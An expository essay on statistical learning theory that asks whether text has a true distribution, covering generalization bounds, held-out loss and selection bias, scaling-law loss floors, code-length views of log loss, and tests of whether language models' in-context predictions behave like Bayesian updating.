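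$$\mu\Big[\sup_{\alpha \in \Lambda} |u'(\alpha) - v_{tr}(\alpha)| > \epsilon\Big] < 9\,\frac{(2l)^h}{h!}\, e^{-\epsilon^2 l/4}$$

The pool has $l + k$ items, each labeled 0 or 1, and $l$ of them form the training set. Each predictor $\alpha$ in the class $\Lambda$ has an error rate of $v_{tr}(\alpha)$ on the training items and $u'(\alpha)$ on the other $k$. The "sup" is the largest gap between these two rates for any predictor in the class, and $\mu$ is the share of all possible training sets for which that gap is more than $\epsilon$. The theorem requires $k \ge l > 2/\epsilon$.

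The remaining symbol, $h$, is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of items that the predictors can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide points in a plane, $h$ is 3.

The proof has three steps:

- Imagine drawing a test set of $l$ items from the remaining $k$. If some predictor's gap is more than $\epsilon$, then in at least half of these draws its error rates on the test set and the training set differ by more than $\epsilon/2$. It is therefore enough to count the draws with this smaller gap and double the result.
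- Only $2l$ items now matter, and on these the predictors can produce at most $1.5(2l)^h/h!$ different patterns of mistakes (provided the sample is larger than $h$).
- For any one pattern, at most a share $3e^{-\epsilon^2 l/4}$ of the ways to halve the $2l$ items divide the mistakes that unevenly.

The 9 in the formula is the product of 2, 1.5 and 3. For straight lines and a gap of 5 percentage points, the bound is about 40 with 50,000 training items, which is useless because a share can't be more than 1. With 100,000 items, the bound is less than one in 100 billion.

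So far this is only coun, and it needs no assumptions about the pool. But a developer has just one split, and the count doesn't show that this split is typical. Training on the English pages and testing on the French ones, for example, would be a very untypical split. Random splitting addresses this by making every possible training set equally probable, so the share of bad splits is also the probability of getting one. Höltgen and Williamson point out that giving every draw the same probability is a form of exchangeability. Here it comes from the developer's random number generator, not from any belief about how people write.

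Höltgen and Williamson hadn't found a theorem quite like theirs in the literature, but the approach is old. In *Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression Algorithms*, Derbeko, El-Yaniv and Meir (2011) describe a similar setting from Vapnik's 1982 work. The pool can contain any items, and the "only element of chance" is which of them end up in the training set. They also reproduce Vapnik's proof that bounds of this kind carry over to i.i.d. data. Drawing a pool i.i.d. and then splitting it at random produces i.i.d. training and test sets, so a bound that holds for every pool also holds for these. The finite result is therefore more general, and assuming a true distribution adds nothing to this step.

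The finite bounds needn't be weaker than the standard i.i.d. bounds, either. *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications* (Yang, 2026) proves bounds for random splits that shrink at the same rate, although they still grow with the VC dimension.

### Networks that can fit random labels

The VC dimension of a large network is enormous. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that for a common type of network it grows at least as fast as the number of parameters times the number of layers. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues report in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) that language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. If a class can produce every pattern of mistakes on $2l$ documents, the bound must allow for $4^l$ patterns. Even if we set $\epsilon$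 to 1, the exponential factor in the bound shrinks far too slowly to offset this, so the bound rules out nothing.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes an experiment that makes it unlikely that training only ever finds a small, simple part of what a network could represent. The researchers replaced the labels in a set of images with random ones and trained standard networks on them. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but on test images from a set with ten classes, their error rate was 90%, the same as for random guessing. Any bound that covers everything these networks can learn, whatever the labels, therefore has to allow for a gap of 90 percentage points between training and test error, even though the same networks do well on new images when they train on the correct labels.

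The experiment is also a problem for the realist's explanation. The random labels were drawn independently from a known distribution, yet success on the training set didn't carry over to new images. So i.i.d. data from a true distribution isn't enough to explain why models generalize. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) similarly write in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the i.i.d. assumption isn't what is at stake in this puzzle. Many researchers think models generalize because training favors simple functions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no known theorem connects an individual function's simplicity with its accuracy on new data. Realists need a further explanation as much as Höltgen and Williamson do.

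Other bounds depend on how many bits it takes to describe the trained model. In the basic version that Finzi and colleagues give, the gap between the expected loss and the training loss is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, at most

$$\Delta \sqrt{\frac{B \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $B$ is the number of bits, $m$ is the number of training documents and $\Delta$ is the range of possible losses. A result that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 lets us use the same formula for random draws from a finite pool, with the pool's average loss in place of the expected loss. But it is no help for a normal language model. With a billion parameters at 4 bits each and ten million documents, the bound on the gap is nearly 12 times the range of possible losses.

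*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) got much better results by treating tokens instead of documents as data points. Finzi and colleagues improved on these, and for a typical model their bound is about 1.8 nats per token above a training loss of about 2. Uniform guessing would give a loss of about 11. Their bound is informative but loose, since the real gap tends to be extremely small. The bounds apply to compressed versions of the models, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) notes that they may not hold for the originals. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses another method and gives a bound of 14.84 bits for the small model GPT-2, compared with 15.62 for random guessing.

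The token-level bounds are the best formal support I can find for a realist reading, because they bound the average loss we would get if we redrew each token from its true distribution given everything before it.

  

A finite pool has no equivalent, since it records only one continuation for nearly every long context. But, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge, the bounds cover only the contexts in the training data, so they don't explain success on held-out documents. The mathematics also works for any joint probability distribution, including one that describes somebody's beliefs.

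### What held-out loss shows

Testing on held-out text avoids most of these difficulties. The model is already fixed when the test begins, so we don't need a bound that covers every model training could have produced, and the size of the network doesn't matter.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 documents drawn at random from those it didn't train on, and the loss per document has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. The sample average will typically be off by 0.005 nats, and in about 95% of such samples it will be within 0.01 nats of the average over all the unused documents. (If developers use the same test set to choose among many models, the winner's score will look slightly too good.)

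Low held-out loss is therefore strong evidence that the model has learned regularities found throughout the pool, such as spelling, grammar and facts that many documents repeat. Realists are right that the model has learned something stable, but these regularities are features of the documents in the pool, and the calculation does not involve a process that produced them.

### Ten million pages out of a billion

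A random test set represents the pool it came from. If developers filtered that pool, it doesn't represent the web pages they started with. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the difference between a sample average and a population average. Let $G_j$ be a model's loss on document $j$, and let $R_j$ be 1 if the document is in the sample and 0 if it isn't. If the sample has $n$ of the $N$ documents and $f = n/N$, then

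$$\bar{G}_n - \bar{G}_N = \rho_{R,G} \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_G$$

Here $\bar{G}_n$ and $\bar{G}_N$ are the average losses in the sample and the population, $\rho_{R,G}$ is the correlation between inclusion and loss across the population, and $\sigma_G$ is the standard deviation of the loss. (Höltgen and Williamson also present this identity, but their version has the sign reversed.)

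The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sample, random or not. The sample average is the population average of $R_jG_j$ divided by $f$, so the gap equals the covariance of $R$ and $G$ divided by $f$. The formula follows from writing the covariance as the correlation times the two standard deviations, where the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. If the model trained on the sample, the correlation will also reflect memorization, so we should use documents the model hasn't seen to isolate the effect of selection.

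Suppose we measure a model's loss on ten million such documents out of a billion, and the correlation between inclusion and loss is 0.005. The size factor is $\sqrt{99}$, or about 9.95, so the gap is about 0.05 standard deviations. A random sample of the same size would typically have a gap of about 0.0003 standard deviations, about 160 times smaller. A random sample of about 400 documents would be as accurate as these ten million.

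A correlation of 0.005 is realistic for people. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for whether Trump voters reported their preference in a large survey before the 2016 US election. For a language model, the resulting gap would be 0.025 nats if the standard deviation is 0.5 nats. That may not matter much, but it is more than half of the improvement in held-out loss that Donaghy and colleagues' model made between 150 billion and 250 billion tokens, so it could change which of two similar models looks better.

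Quality filters can produce much larger correlations, because they select pages for features that also affect loss. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method, which scores pages with a small language model and keeps those the model predicts well. Another method uses a classifier trained to distinguish a small set of trusted documents from ordinary web pages. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score enough to pass such a filter.

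Suppose a filter keeps the top-scoring tenth of pages, and its scores and a model's losses are jointly normally distributed with a correlation of −0.3. The average loss on the kept pages will be about 0.53 standard deviations lower than on all the pages, and the correlation between being kept and loss will be about −0.18.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on pages that had passed increasingly strict classifier-based filters. They then tested the models on a trusted set of documents, divided into ten groups by the classifier's score. As the filter got stricter, loss fell on the highest-scoring group and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring group. A developer who tested only on pages that passed the filter could miss that rise.

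Meng stresses that we can't estimate the correlation from the sample alone, because every document in it has $R_j = 1$. Developers are in a better position than pollsters because they can keep the rejected pages and measure the loss on them, though they can't do this for pages that nobody collected.

### Text from next year

Höltgen and Williamson want populations to include future cases, and we can define a population of all web pages from 2020 to 2027. But the training set of a model trained in 2026 contains no pages from 2027, so it isn't a random draw from that population. Most splits of the population are still good ones, but the theorem gives us no reason to think that a split by date is among them. Meng's identity still holds, but nobody knows the correlation in it yet. The same goes for the prompts people will write when they use the model. In both cases, we have to judge that the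 new text will resemble the old in the ways that matter for prediction.

Even if there is a true distribution, realists still need the judgement that new text will resemble old text. If all pages through 2027 were independent draws from one distribution, low loss on the old pages would be good evidence of low loss on the new ones. But even if one distribution produced every page through 2026, we could conclude nothing about 2027 without assuming that the same distribution will still be producing pages then, which is the same judgement in different words. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the i.i.d. assumption a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) adds that no finite record can establish it, so a learner has to take it as an axiom.

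A realist would say the distribution shifted when heads became rarer in the second year of coin reports. That describes the change, but believing in a distribution wouldn't have helped anyone predict it.

Some sceptics about AI accept the realist's premise but reach a more pessimistic conclusion. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that machine learning can generalize only if training, test and deployment data all come from the same fixed distribution, and that human behaviour can't meet this condition. Good test results would then not guarantee later performance. That is correct, but models can perform well without a guarantee. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's model learned to predict Wikipedia articles, although no one would claim that the random programs it trained on and Wikipedia's writers share a distribution.

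A realist could reply that stable patterns need a cause, since the success of language models would otherwise be a coincidence, but we can name causes without mentioning a distribution. Children learn roughly the same grammar as their parents, publishers keep to the same spellings, and rivers rarely move. These are good reasons to expect a model from 2026 to handle the grammar and geography of pages from 2027, but they give us no reason to expect it to know that year's news. Assuming that the distribution will stay the same is less useful, because it treats grammar and news alike.

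A distribution supports predictions about new data when we know the mechanism that produces the data. Researchers who write a program to generate an artificial language can tell from the code that it will follow the same rules tomorrow. For human text, we can base such predictions only on what we know about the people who write it and the world they write about.

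## Does the floor of the loss curve measure the entropy of text?

Loss curves give realists another piece of evidence. As developers train larger models on more text, the held-out loss falls by smaller and smaller amounts, and the curves that researchers fit to these losses usually level off at a positive constant. We would expect this if text came from a random process, because no predictor can have an expected loss below the entropy of its source. Many papers therefore treat the constant as the entropy of text. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) defines it as the "irreducible entropy" of the data distribution, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates it with the loss of the best possible predictor. If these papers are right, researchers have measured a property of the true distribution without observing the distribution itself.

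### The constant in the Chinchilla formula

The best-known curve of this kind comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models and in 2022 published the formula

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss in nats per token, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as models grow and the third shrinks as the data grow, which leaves $E$. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $E$ at 1.69. The formula is named after Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that they also trained.

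In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published plot by reading each loss off the colour of its dot. They refitted the data and estimated $E$ at 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03, about four standard errors from the original value. The original team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the reconstruction and refit with 115 points and found that the uncertainty in one quantity derived from the exponents was more than forty times larger than the 2022 paper had reported.

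For a model of Chinchilla's size with 20 training tokens per parameter, the original fit and the refit predict similar losses, 1.92 and 1.97 nats. But the original fit implies that better training could remove 0.23 nats of that loss, while the refit implies 0.16. The colour scale on the plot runs from 2 to 5, so both values of $E$ are below the range of the data.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When they extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest amount of computing in each set, the estimates of the computing needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. These figures concern losses at a particular larger scale, not $E$ itself, but $E$ is the limit of the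 same extrapolation, so it is even further from the data.

The fitted constant also depends on the formula. An earlier scaling law, from 2020, has no constant, so its predicted loss falls toward zero. The data do favour some levelling off. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving the constant out of a fit to six Pythia models changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the mean squared error almost ten times larger. But a curve can level off without having a high floor. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), the Chinchilla formula gave a substantial constant for models of computer code, while a rival formula called Farseer gave a limit close to zero. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists several more alternatives and states that its own analysis assumes the Chinchilla formula is correct.

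### Estimates from 1951 to 2026

Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English in 1951. He reduced text to 27 symbols, the letters and the space. If all were equally likely, each would carry 4.76 bits. Accounting for the frequencies of single letters lowers this to 4.03 bits, and accounting for the previous letter as well lowers it to 3.32. Shannon had no reliable counts for long contexts, so he asked a reader to guess each letter of a passage and recorded how many guesses it took. With 100 letters of context, he put the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

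Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) give a much more recent estimate in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They tested 77 publicly available models on English pages from an August 2026 web crawl and estimated the floor at 0.317 nats (0.46 bits) per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334 nats. They also trained their own models on educational web pages, with at most 512 bytes of context. For these models they used a floor of 0.593 bits per byte, and the best existing model they tested under the same context limit reached 0.638.

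Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call uncertainty about the floor their most important limitation. It matters even for fairly large models. One group of models with 9.7 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte on the recent pages. Better models could remove 0.113 to 0.186 nats per byte of that loss, depending on the floor.

The estimate of 0.46 bits lies below Shannon's whole range, but this doesn't show that he was wrong, because he used a different alphabet, a different text and a much shorter context. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains that, for a given distribution, knowing more of the past never raises the entropy of the next token, so each context length has its own floor.

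The floor also depends on the tokenizer, but researchers can easily correct for that. A floor of 0.317 nats per byte would be about 1.80 nats per token with the Motif 3 tokenizer and about 1.43 with the Qwen3.5 tokenizer, whose tokens are shorter on average. The choice of corpus is harder to correct for. A filter that removes pages full of serial numbers will lower the floor, and no particular amount of filtering gives the entropy of text as such.

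Finally, the loss may level off at different values for different kinds of model. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compares two designs for models that handle both text and images. It fits one shared constant to both, because separate constants could absorb other differences between the designs "without reliably identifying distinct entropy limits". This is a sensible way to compare designs, but it means the shared floor is an assumption, not a finding. The paper also assumes that both designs' architectural error would fall to zero as they grew. If one design's error didn't, its loss would level off above the entropy, and the curve alone would not reveal this.

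### Which process has this entropy?

Realists could accept all this and say that the entropy of text is simply hard to measure. But first they have to specify what they are measuring. The usual definition of the entropy rate is

$$h = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} H(X_1, \dots, X_n)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the joint distribution of the first $n$ tokens. The limit exists for every stationary process over a finite vocabulary. It need not exist for human writing, whose statistics change over time.

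Entropy is a property of a distribution, not of a text. Twenty tosses that alternate between heads and tails could have come from a fair coin, with an entropy rate of 1 bit per toss, or from a machine that always alternates, with an entropy rate of 0. A longer alternating sequence would make the fair coin less believable, but only because we are comparing two processes we have already specified.

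Even then, one sequence may not be enough to determine the entropy rate. Suppose we pick either a fair coin or a coin that always lands heads, with equal probability, and toss it forever. The entropy rate of this process is half a bit per toss. But on a single sequence, the best predictor's average loss approaches 1 bit per toss if the coin is fair and 0 if it always lands heads.

The refitted Chinchilla constant, about 2.6 bits per token, is too large to be the entropy of any realistic corpus or finite population of documents. A predictor that had stored the whole corpus of Donaghy and colleagues would have a loss of only about 0.02 bits per token. Identifying one document in a finite population of a trillion different documents of the same average length would take 40 bits, or about 0.03 bits per token, and the constant is nearly ninety times that. Either the constant is the entropy of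 a random process that could have written other texts, or it reflects the limits of the models.

*Scaling Laws for Code* suggests that a loss formula with a limit near zero might suit models with long contexts better, because a long opening that occurs only once in the data has only one continuation there. But a model could reach that limit only by storing the dataset.

Held-out losses can't settle the matter either, because any model's average loss on new text is only an upper estimate of the entropy. To get a lower limit, we need to know something about the source. Shin and Kim could calculate one for their artificial language because they had written the program that generated it.

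### Log loss as the length of a message

Another way to read the loss needs no source at all. Suppose we want to turn texts into strings of zeros and ones so that no text's codeword is the beginning of another's. As Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, explain, the lengths $\ell(x)$ of the codewords must then satisfy Kraft's inequality,

$$\sum_x 2^{-\ell(x)} \le 1$$

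Conversely, any probabilities $q(x)$ give us a code in which text $x$ takes about $-\log_2 q(x)$ bits, with at most one extra bit for rounding. Log loss in bits is therefore the size of the text after compression with the model. A model with a loss of 0.638 bits per byte could compress a megabyte of text to about 80 kilobytes. This size depends only on the model and the text, wherever the text came from.

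The British statistician Philip Dawid gave this approach a philosophical basis in 1984. His prequential principle (from "predictive" and "sequential") holds that we should judge a forecaster only by the forecasts it made and what then happened, not by what it would have forecast in other circumstances. This excludes judging it by expected loss, which averages over texts that never occurred.

The corresponding code works as follows. Alice wants to send Bob the tosses HHT, and both of them know Laplace's rule.

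- Before the first toss, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2, so sending H costs 1 bit. Bob decodes it, and both of them record one head.
- The rule now gives heads a probability of 2/3, so the second H costs 0.585 bits.
- After two heads, the rule gives tails a probability of 1/4, so T costs 2 bits.

The total is 3.585 bits, which is $\log_2 12$, because the rule gives HHT a probability of 1/12. (Real programs encode the whole message together, so they don't round up fractions of a bit at each step.) Alice never tells Bob the coin's probability of heads.

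*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes the same procedure for neural networks. Alice and Bob start with identical networks and the same training program. Alice encodes the next item using the current network's predictions, Bob decodes it, and both train on it in exactly the same way. At the end, Bob has both the data and the trained network, although Alice never sent him any parameters. If a model goes through its corpus once, the message's length is the sum of the losses on each batch just before the model trains on it, and ordinary training software already calculates these losses.

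### Regret instead of distance from the truth

We can compare a predictor's total log loss with that of the best predictor in some class, chosen with hindsight. The difference is called the regret, and it is defined even if there is no true distribution to measure the predictor against.

On the ten coin reports, seven of them "heads", Laplace's rule has a total loss of 10.37 bits. The best constant predictor, which always predicts 0.7, loses 8.81 bits, so the regret is 1.55 bits. Always predicting 0.5 loses 10 bits, less than Laplace's rule, so learning the frequency doesn't reduce the loss on such a short list. On the pool of 1,000 reports with 620 heads, Laplace's rule loses 962.7 bits and the best constant predictor loses 958.0. The regret is 4.7 bits, or less than 0.005 bits per report.

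We can prove a limit on this regret for every possible list. There are $\binom{n}{h}$ lists of $n$ reports with $h$ heads. A constant predictor gives them all the same probability, which can't be more than $1/\binom{n}{h}$, since the probabilities would otherwise add up to more than 1. Laplace's rule gives each of them exactly

$$\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{h}}$$

so its regret is never more than $\log_2(n+1)$. For 1,000 reports, that is just under 10 bits, even if somebody wrote the reports to fool the rule.

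The strength of the guarantee depends on which predictors we compare with. On an alternating sequence, Laplace's rule has low regret compared with constant predictors, yet it still loses about a bit per toss. Its regret is much higher if we also compare it with predictors that look at the previous toss. Anyone who uses regret therefore has to choose a comparison class, whereas realists have a single standard for every predictor.

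### Paying for the lookup table

Codes also help with the memorizing predictor. If Bob already had a table of every document in the corpus, Alice could identify each one with 29 bits. But he doesn't have it, and sending him the table would take at least as many bits as sending the corpus. Once we count those bits, memorization no longer looks like the best way to predict. This argument doesn't rely on unseen text or a distribution behind it.

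This is the idea behind minimum description length, a principle that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. We prefer the model that gives the shortest total description of the model and the data. In the simplest version, called a two-part code, Alice first sends the model and then the data encoded with that model. The table shows the length of the message she needs to send the 1,000 coin reports.

| Method | Bits |
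|---|---|
| Always give "heads" a probability of 0.5 | 1,000.0 |
| Send the number of heads, then use that frequency as the probability | 968.0 |
| Use Laplace's rule and update after each report | 962.7 |
| Best constant predictor, if Bob already knew it | 958.0 |

The two-part code is slightly wasteful because, after Alice has announced 620 heads, it still reserves codewords for lists with other numbers of heads. The waste can be far greater for neural networks, since Alice would have to send billions of parameters. Updating the model as one goes avoids this waste.

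*Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) uses a third kind of code to compare economic theories of choice. The code gives every possible dataset the same regret, measured against the version of the theory that fits that dataset best. For three coin tosses and constant predictors, that regret is 1.53 bits, whereas the regret of Laplace's rule is 0.83 bits for HHT and 2 bits for HHH. The shared regret measures how flexible a theory is, because a theory that can fit many different datasets has to give them longer codewords. Two of the theories have two adjustable parameters each, but the shared regret is 1.88 nats for one and 5.12 nats for the other.

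Cueva puts "true" in quotation marks when describing the data's source and adds in a footnote that "we need not presume the existence of a literally true data-generating probability distribution". The method uses probabilities to make codes. Cueva tested it on artificial datasets generated from known sources, and it picked the right theory 99% of the time, but the calculation for a real dataset doesn't use a source.

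Other researchers use the same codes but still assume a true distribution. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, assume that the data are i.i.d. draws from one, and split the expected length of a two-part code into the bits needed to describe the model, the entropy of the data, and the model's divergence from the true distribution. Donoway and colleagues make the same assumption. Both groups do so because they want to draw conclusions about new data. A code length describes only data we already have, so a short code for today's web pages doesn't guarantee a short code for next year's. Yang and colleagues found that regret during training closely tracked the gap between training and test performance on two collections of images, with correlations above 0.9, but their mathematical guarantee for new images also assumes a distribution.

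### Random to whom?

On the coding view, the fitted constant is the number of bits per byte that one family of compression programs would need if its present trend continued. A completely different program might need far fewer. Most strings have no short description, since at most one string in 1,024 has a program at least 10 bits shorter than itself. But it is nearly impossible to prove that a particular string has no short description. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites Gregory Chaitin's theorem that, within any given formal system, no proof can show that a particular string needs a program longer than a certain limit, which is often no more than a few thousand bits. So nobody could prove from the text alone that a terabyte of web pages has no description much shorter than the ones we know.

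Finzi and colleagues take a position between the realist's and the coder's. They think that how random something is depends on how much computing the observer can do. Let $\mathcal{P}_T$ be the set of programs that calculate probabilities within a time limit $T$, and let $|P|$ be the length of program $P$ in bits. For data $X$, they look for the program

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \Big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big] \Big\}$$

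The length of $P^*$ is the epiplexity of the data, the structure that an observer with this time limit can learn. The remaining expected loss is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to the same observer.

The area under the loss curve above the final loss gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. For a very large model and a single pass through a trillion tokens, the refitted Chinchilla curve gives about 49 billion nats, or roughly 9 gigabytes. Encoding the same tokens with the final model would take about 1.9 trillion nats. By this estimate, structure makes up less than 3% of the total, and the rest is unpredictable to the model.

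The output of a pseudorandom generator can look far more random than its entropy implies. A generator might stretch a random 256-bit seed into a million bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. The output has only 256 bits of entropy, because the seed determines all of it. But Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is nearly a million bits for any observer limited to efficient programs. A language model trained on such output would level off at a loss of about 1 bit per bit of output, almost 4,000 times the entropy rate.

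Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, proves a related result about the trained model itself. If an efficient model predicts the output of a pseudorandom generator at least as well as uniform guessing does, it must be almost identical to uniform guessing. If the model's average log loss on pseudorandom strings differed noticeably from its average on truly random ones, we could use the loss as an efficient test to tell them apart, and by definition no such test exists. Uniform guessing has the lowest possible average loss on truly random strings, so the model must be very close to it. Both results assume that secure pseudorandom generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. Fortnow concludes that models with limited computing power have to treat complicated processes as random.

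Finzi and colleagues also ran experiments in which they knew the entropy. They used Rule 30, a simple program that repeatedly updates a row of zeros and ones. When a model used the starting row to predict the row eight updates later, its loss reached the known entropy. The loss of a model that predicted the starting row from the later one stayed above it, although the chain rule gives the same total entropy in both directions. In a related experiment, they hid some of the starting digits. The models eventually reached the lowest possible loss, but the computing they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden digits, so anyone who stopped sooner would have measured a higher loss.

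English shows a similar asymmetry. Several researchers have found that models reach a lower loss when predicting it left to right than right to left. A true distribution of text would have the same entropy either way, so at least the higher of the two losses must include something besides entropy.

Losses can also drop suddenly. With another program, Rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that computed the rows in between first. Above a certain amount of compute, the second approach abruptly gave a much shorter description of the data. A curve fitted only to the smaller runs would not have predicted this. They expect such cases to be rare in natural data, but a fitted floor is correct only if none occur at any larger scale.

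This middle position still includes a true distribution, because the data $X$ in the definition is a random variable. In applications to machine learning, Finzi and colleagues usually take $X$ to be a collection of i.i.d. samples. Someone who doubts that text has a true distribution can treat the distribution of $X$ as a belief instead. Either way, we can't infer the entropy of a source directly from a plateau in the loss, because the plateau might reflect the observer's limits.

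Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, in which a detective story names the murderer near the end. If there are six suspects, a reader who considers them equally likely has a loss of about 2.6 bits on the name, while a reader who has solved the case has almost none. The author may have known the answer before writing the first page. How random the name is therefore seems to depend on who is predicting it, what they have read and how long they have had to think.

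If the floor stayed in the same place as architectures changed and contexts and computing budgets grew, that would be stronger evidence for realists than any fit so far, because it would be less likely that the models' limitations caused it. It would show that the corpus contains a great deal that none of our methods can predict. But a corpus full of encrypted messages would also produce a stable floor, as would arbitrary choices that writers made for reasons they never wrote down, and neither requires a probability distribution over everything people might have written.

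## Do trained language models predict as if they were learning a hidden distribution?

Whether or not text has a true distribution, every language model defines its own distribution over sequences. Anyone who can run the model can calculate its probabilities, so researchers can check whether this distribution has the symmetry that de Finetti's theorem requires. If it does, the model predicts exactly as if it had a prior over hidden distributions and updated it on the data. This wouldn't show that the data came from a hidden distribution. Laplace's rule, for example, predicts as if it were learning a coin's probability of heads even if somebody made up the list of tosses.

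Language models lack this symmetry for text in general, because word order matters. Researchers instead use prompts that list similar items, such as coin tosses or question-answer pairs. A model is exchangeable in context if, after some opening text, it gives such a list the same probability in any order. Researchers are interested in this property because of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Many explain this ability as Bayesian inference, in which the examples shift an implicit prior toward the hidden task most likely to have produced them.

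### Predictions that should not drift

Fifty tosses with 25 heads can come in more than 10¹⁴ orders, so nobody can compare them all. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability instead, the martingale property. It requires that, for every past and every $k$,

$$P(X_{n+1} = x \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) = P(X_{n+k} = x \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

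To get the right-hand side, we let the model continue the list up to item $n+k-1$, record its prediction for item $n+k$, and average over all possible continuations. The present prediction must therefore equal the expected future one. Exchangeability implies this because swapping items $n+1$ and $n+k$ leaves the joint probability unchanged, so both items have the same distribution given the first $n$ items.

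Laplace's rule has the property that its expected prediction after the next toss equals its current prediction. After seven heads in ten tosses, it gives heads a probability of 8/12. Another head would raise this to 9/13 and a tail would lower it to 8/13. Weighted by their probabilities, 8/12 and 4/12, these average to 8/12. The rule that gives 0.9 to whichever side is ahead lacks this property. After a single head, it gives heads a probability of 0.9. A tail on the next toss would tie the count and lower this to 0.5, so the expected prediction after that toss is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86.

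A rule can also pass the test without being exchangeable. Suppose the probability of heads starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way toward 1 after each head and toward 0 after each tail. A prediction of $p$ becomes $0.9p + 0.1$ with probability $p$ and $0.9p$ otherwise, so its average is still $p$. But recent tosses count for more, so THH has a probability of 0.1136 and HTH has a probability of 0.1114.

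### Coins, bell curves and patients

Falck and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, on some tasks, GPT-4. They gave each model a list of independent draws from a known distribution and had it continue the list many times. They then measured whether the average generated value changed along the list, and whether each value was as closely related to values further on as to the next one. They compared both measurements with those from a Bayesian model that started from a vague prior and generated lists in the same way.

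In the third task, the items were short texts about patients. A patient had a disease with probability 0.7 if they had a symptom and 0.3 if they did not.

| Task | Items in the prompt | Items generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian range, with GPT-4 the main exception |
| Coin tosses | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by every model but GPT-3.5 |
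| Symptoms and diseases | 80 | 40 | Violations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

On coin tosses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the larger GPT-3, possibly because their developers had trained them further to follow instructions. Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly a model's uncertainty about the coin shrank as the prompt got longer. It shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and closer to that rate for Mistral and the larger GPT-3.

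Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. The long coin-toss lists are weaker evidence for this than they look because, as the researchers themselves note, a model can slip out of the task partway through. A model with a 1% chance of slipping at each step will slip at least once in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. Slips are a less convincing explanation for the other two tasks, where the continuations were only half as long as the prompts. All of these models date from 2020 to 2023, so the results may not hold for current ones.

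### Later tests

In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues had two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in view. They read each option's probability directly from the model instead of estimating it from samples. In their main example, Llama's average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. They point out that steady averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it. Putting five independently drawn answers in the prompt removed most of the early drift. Further training that penalized differences between early and later predictions also reduced it.

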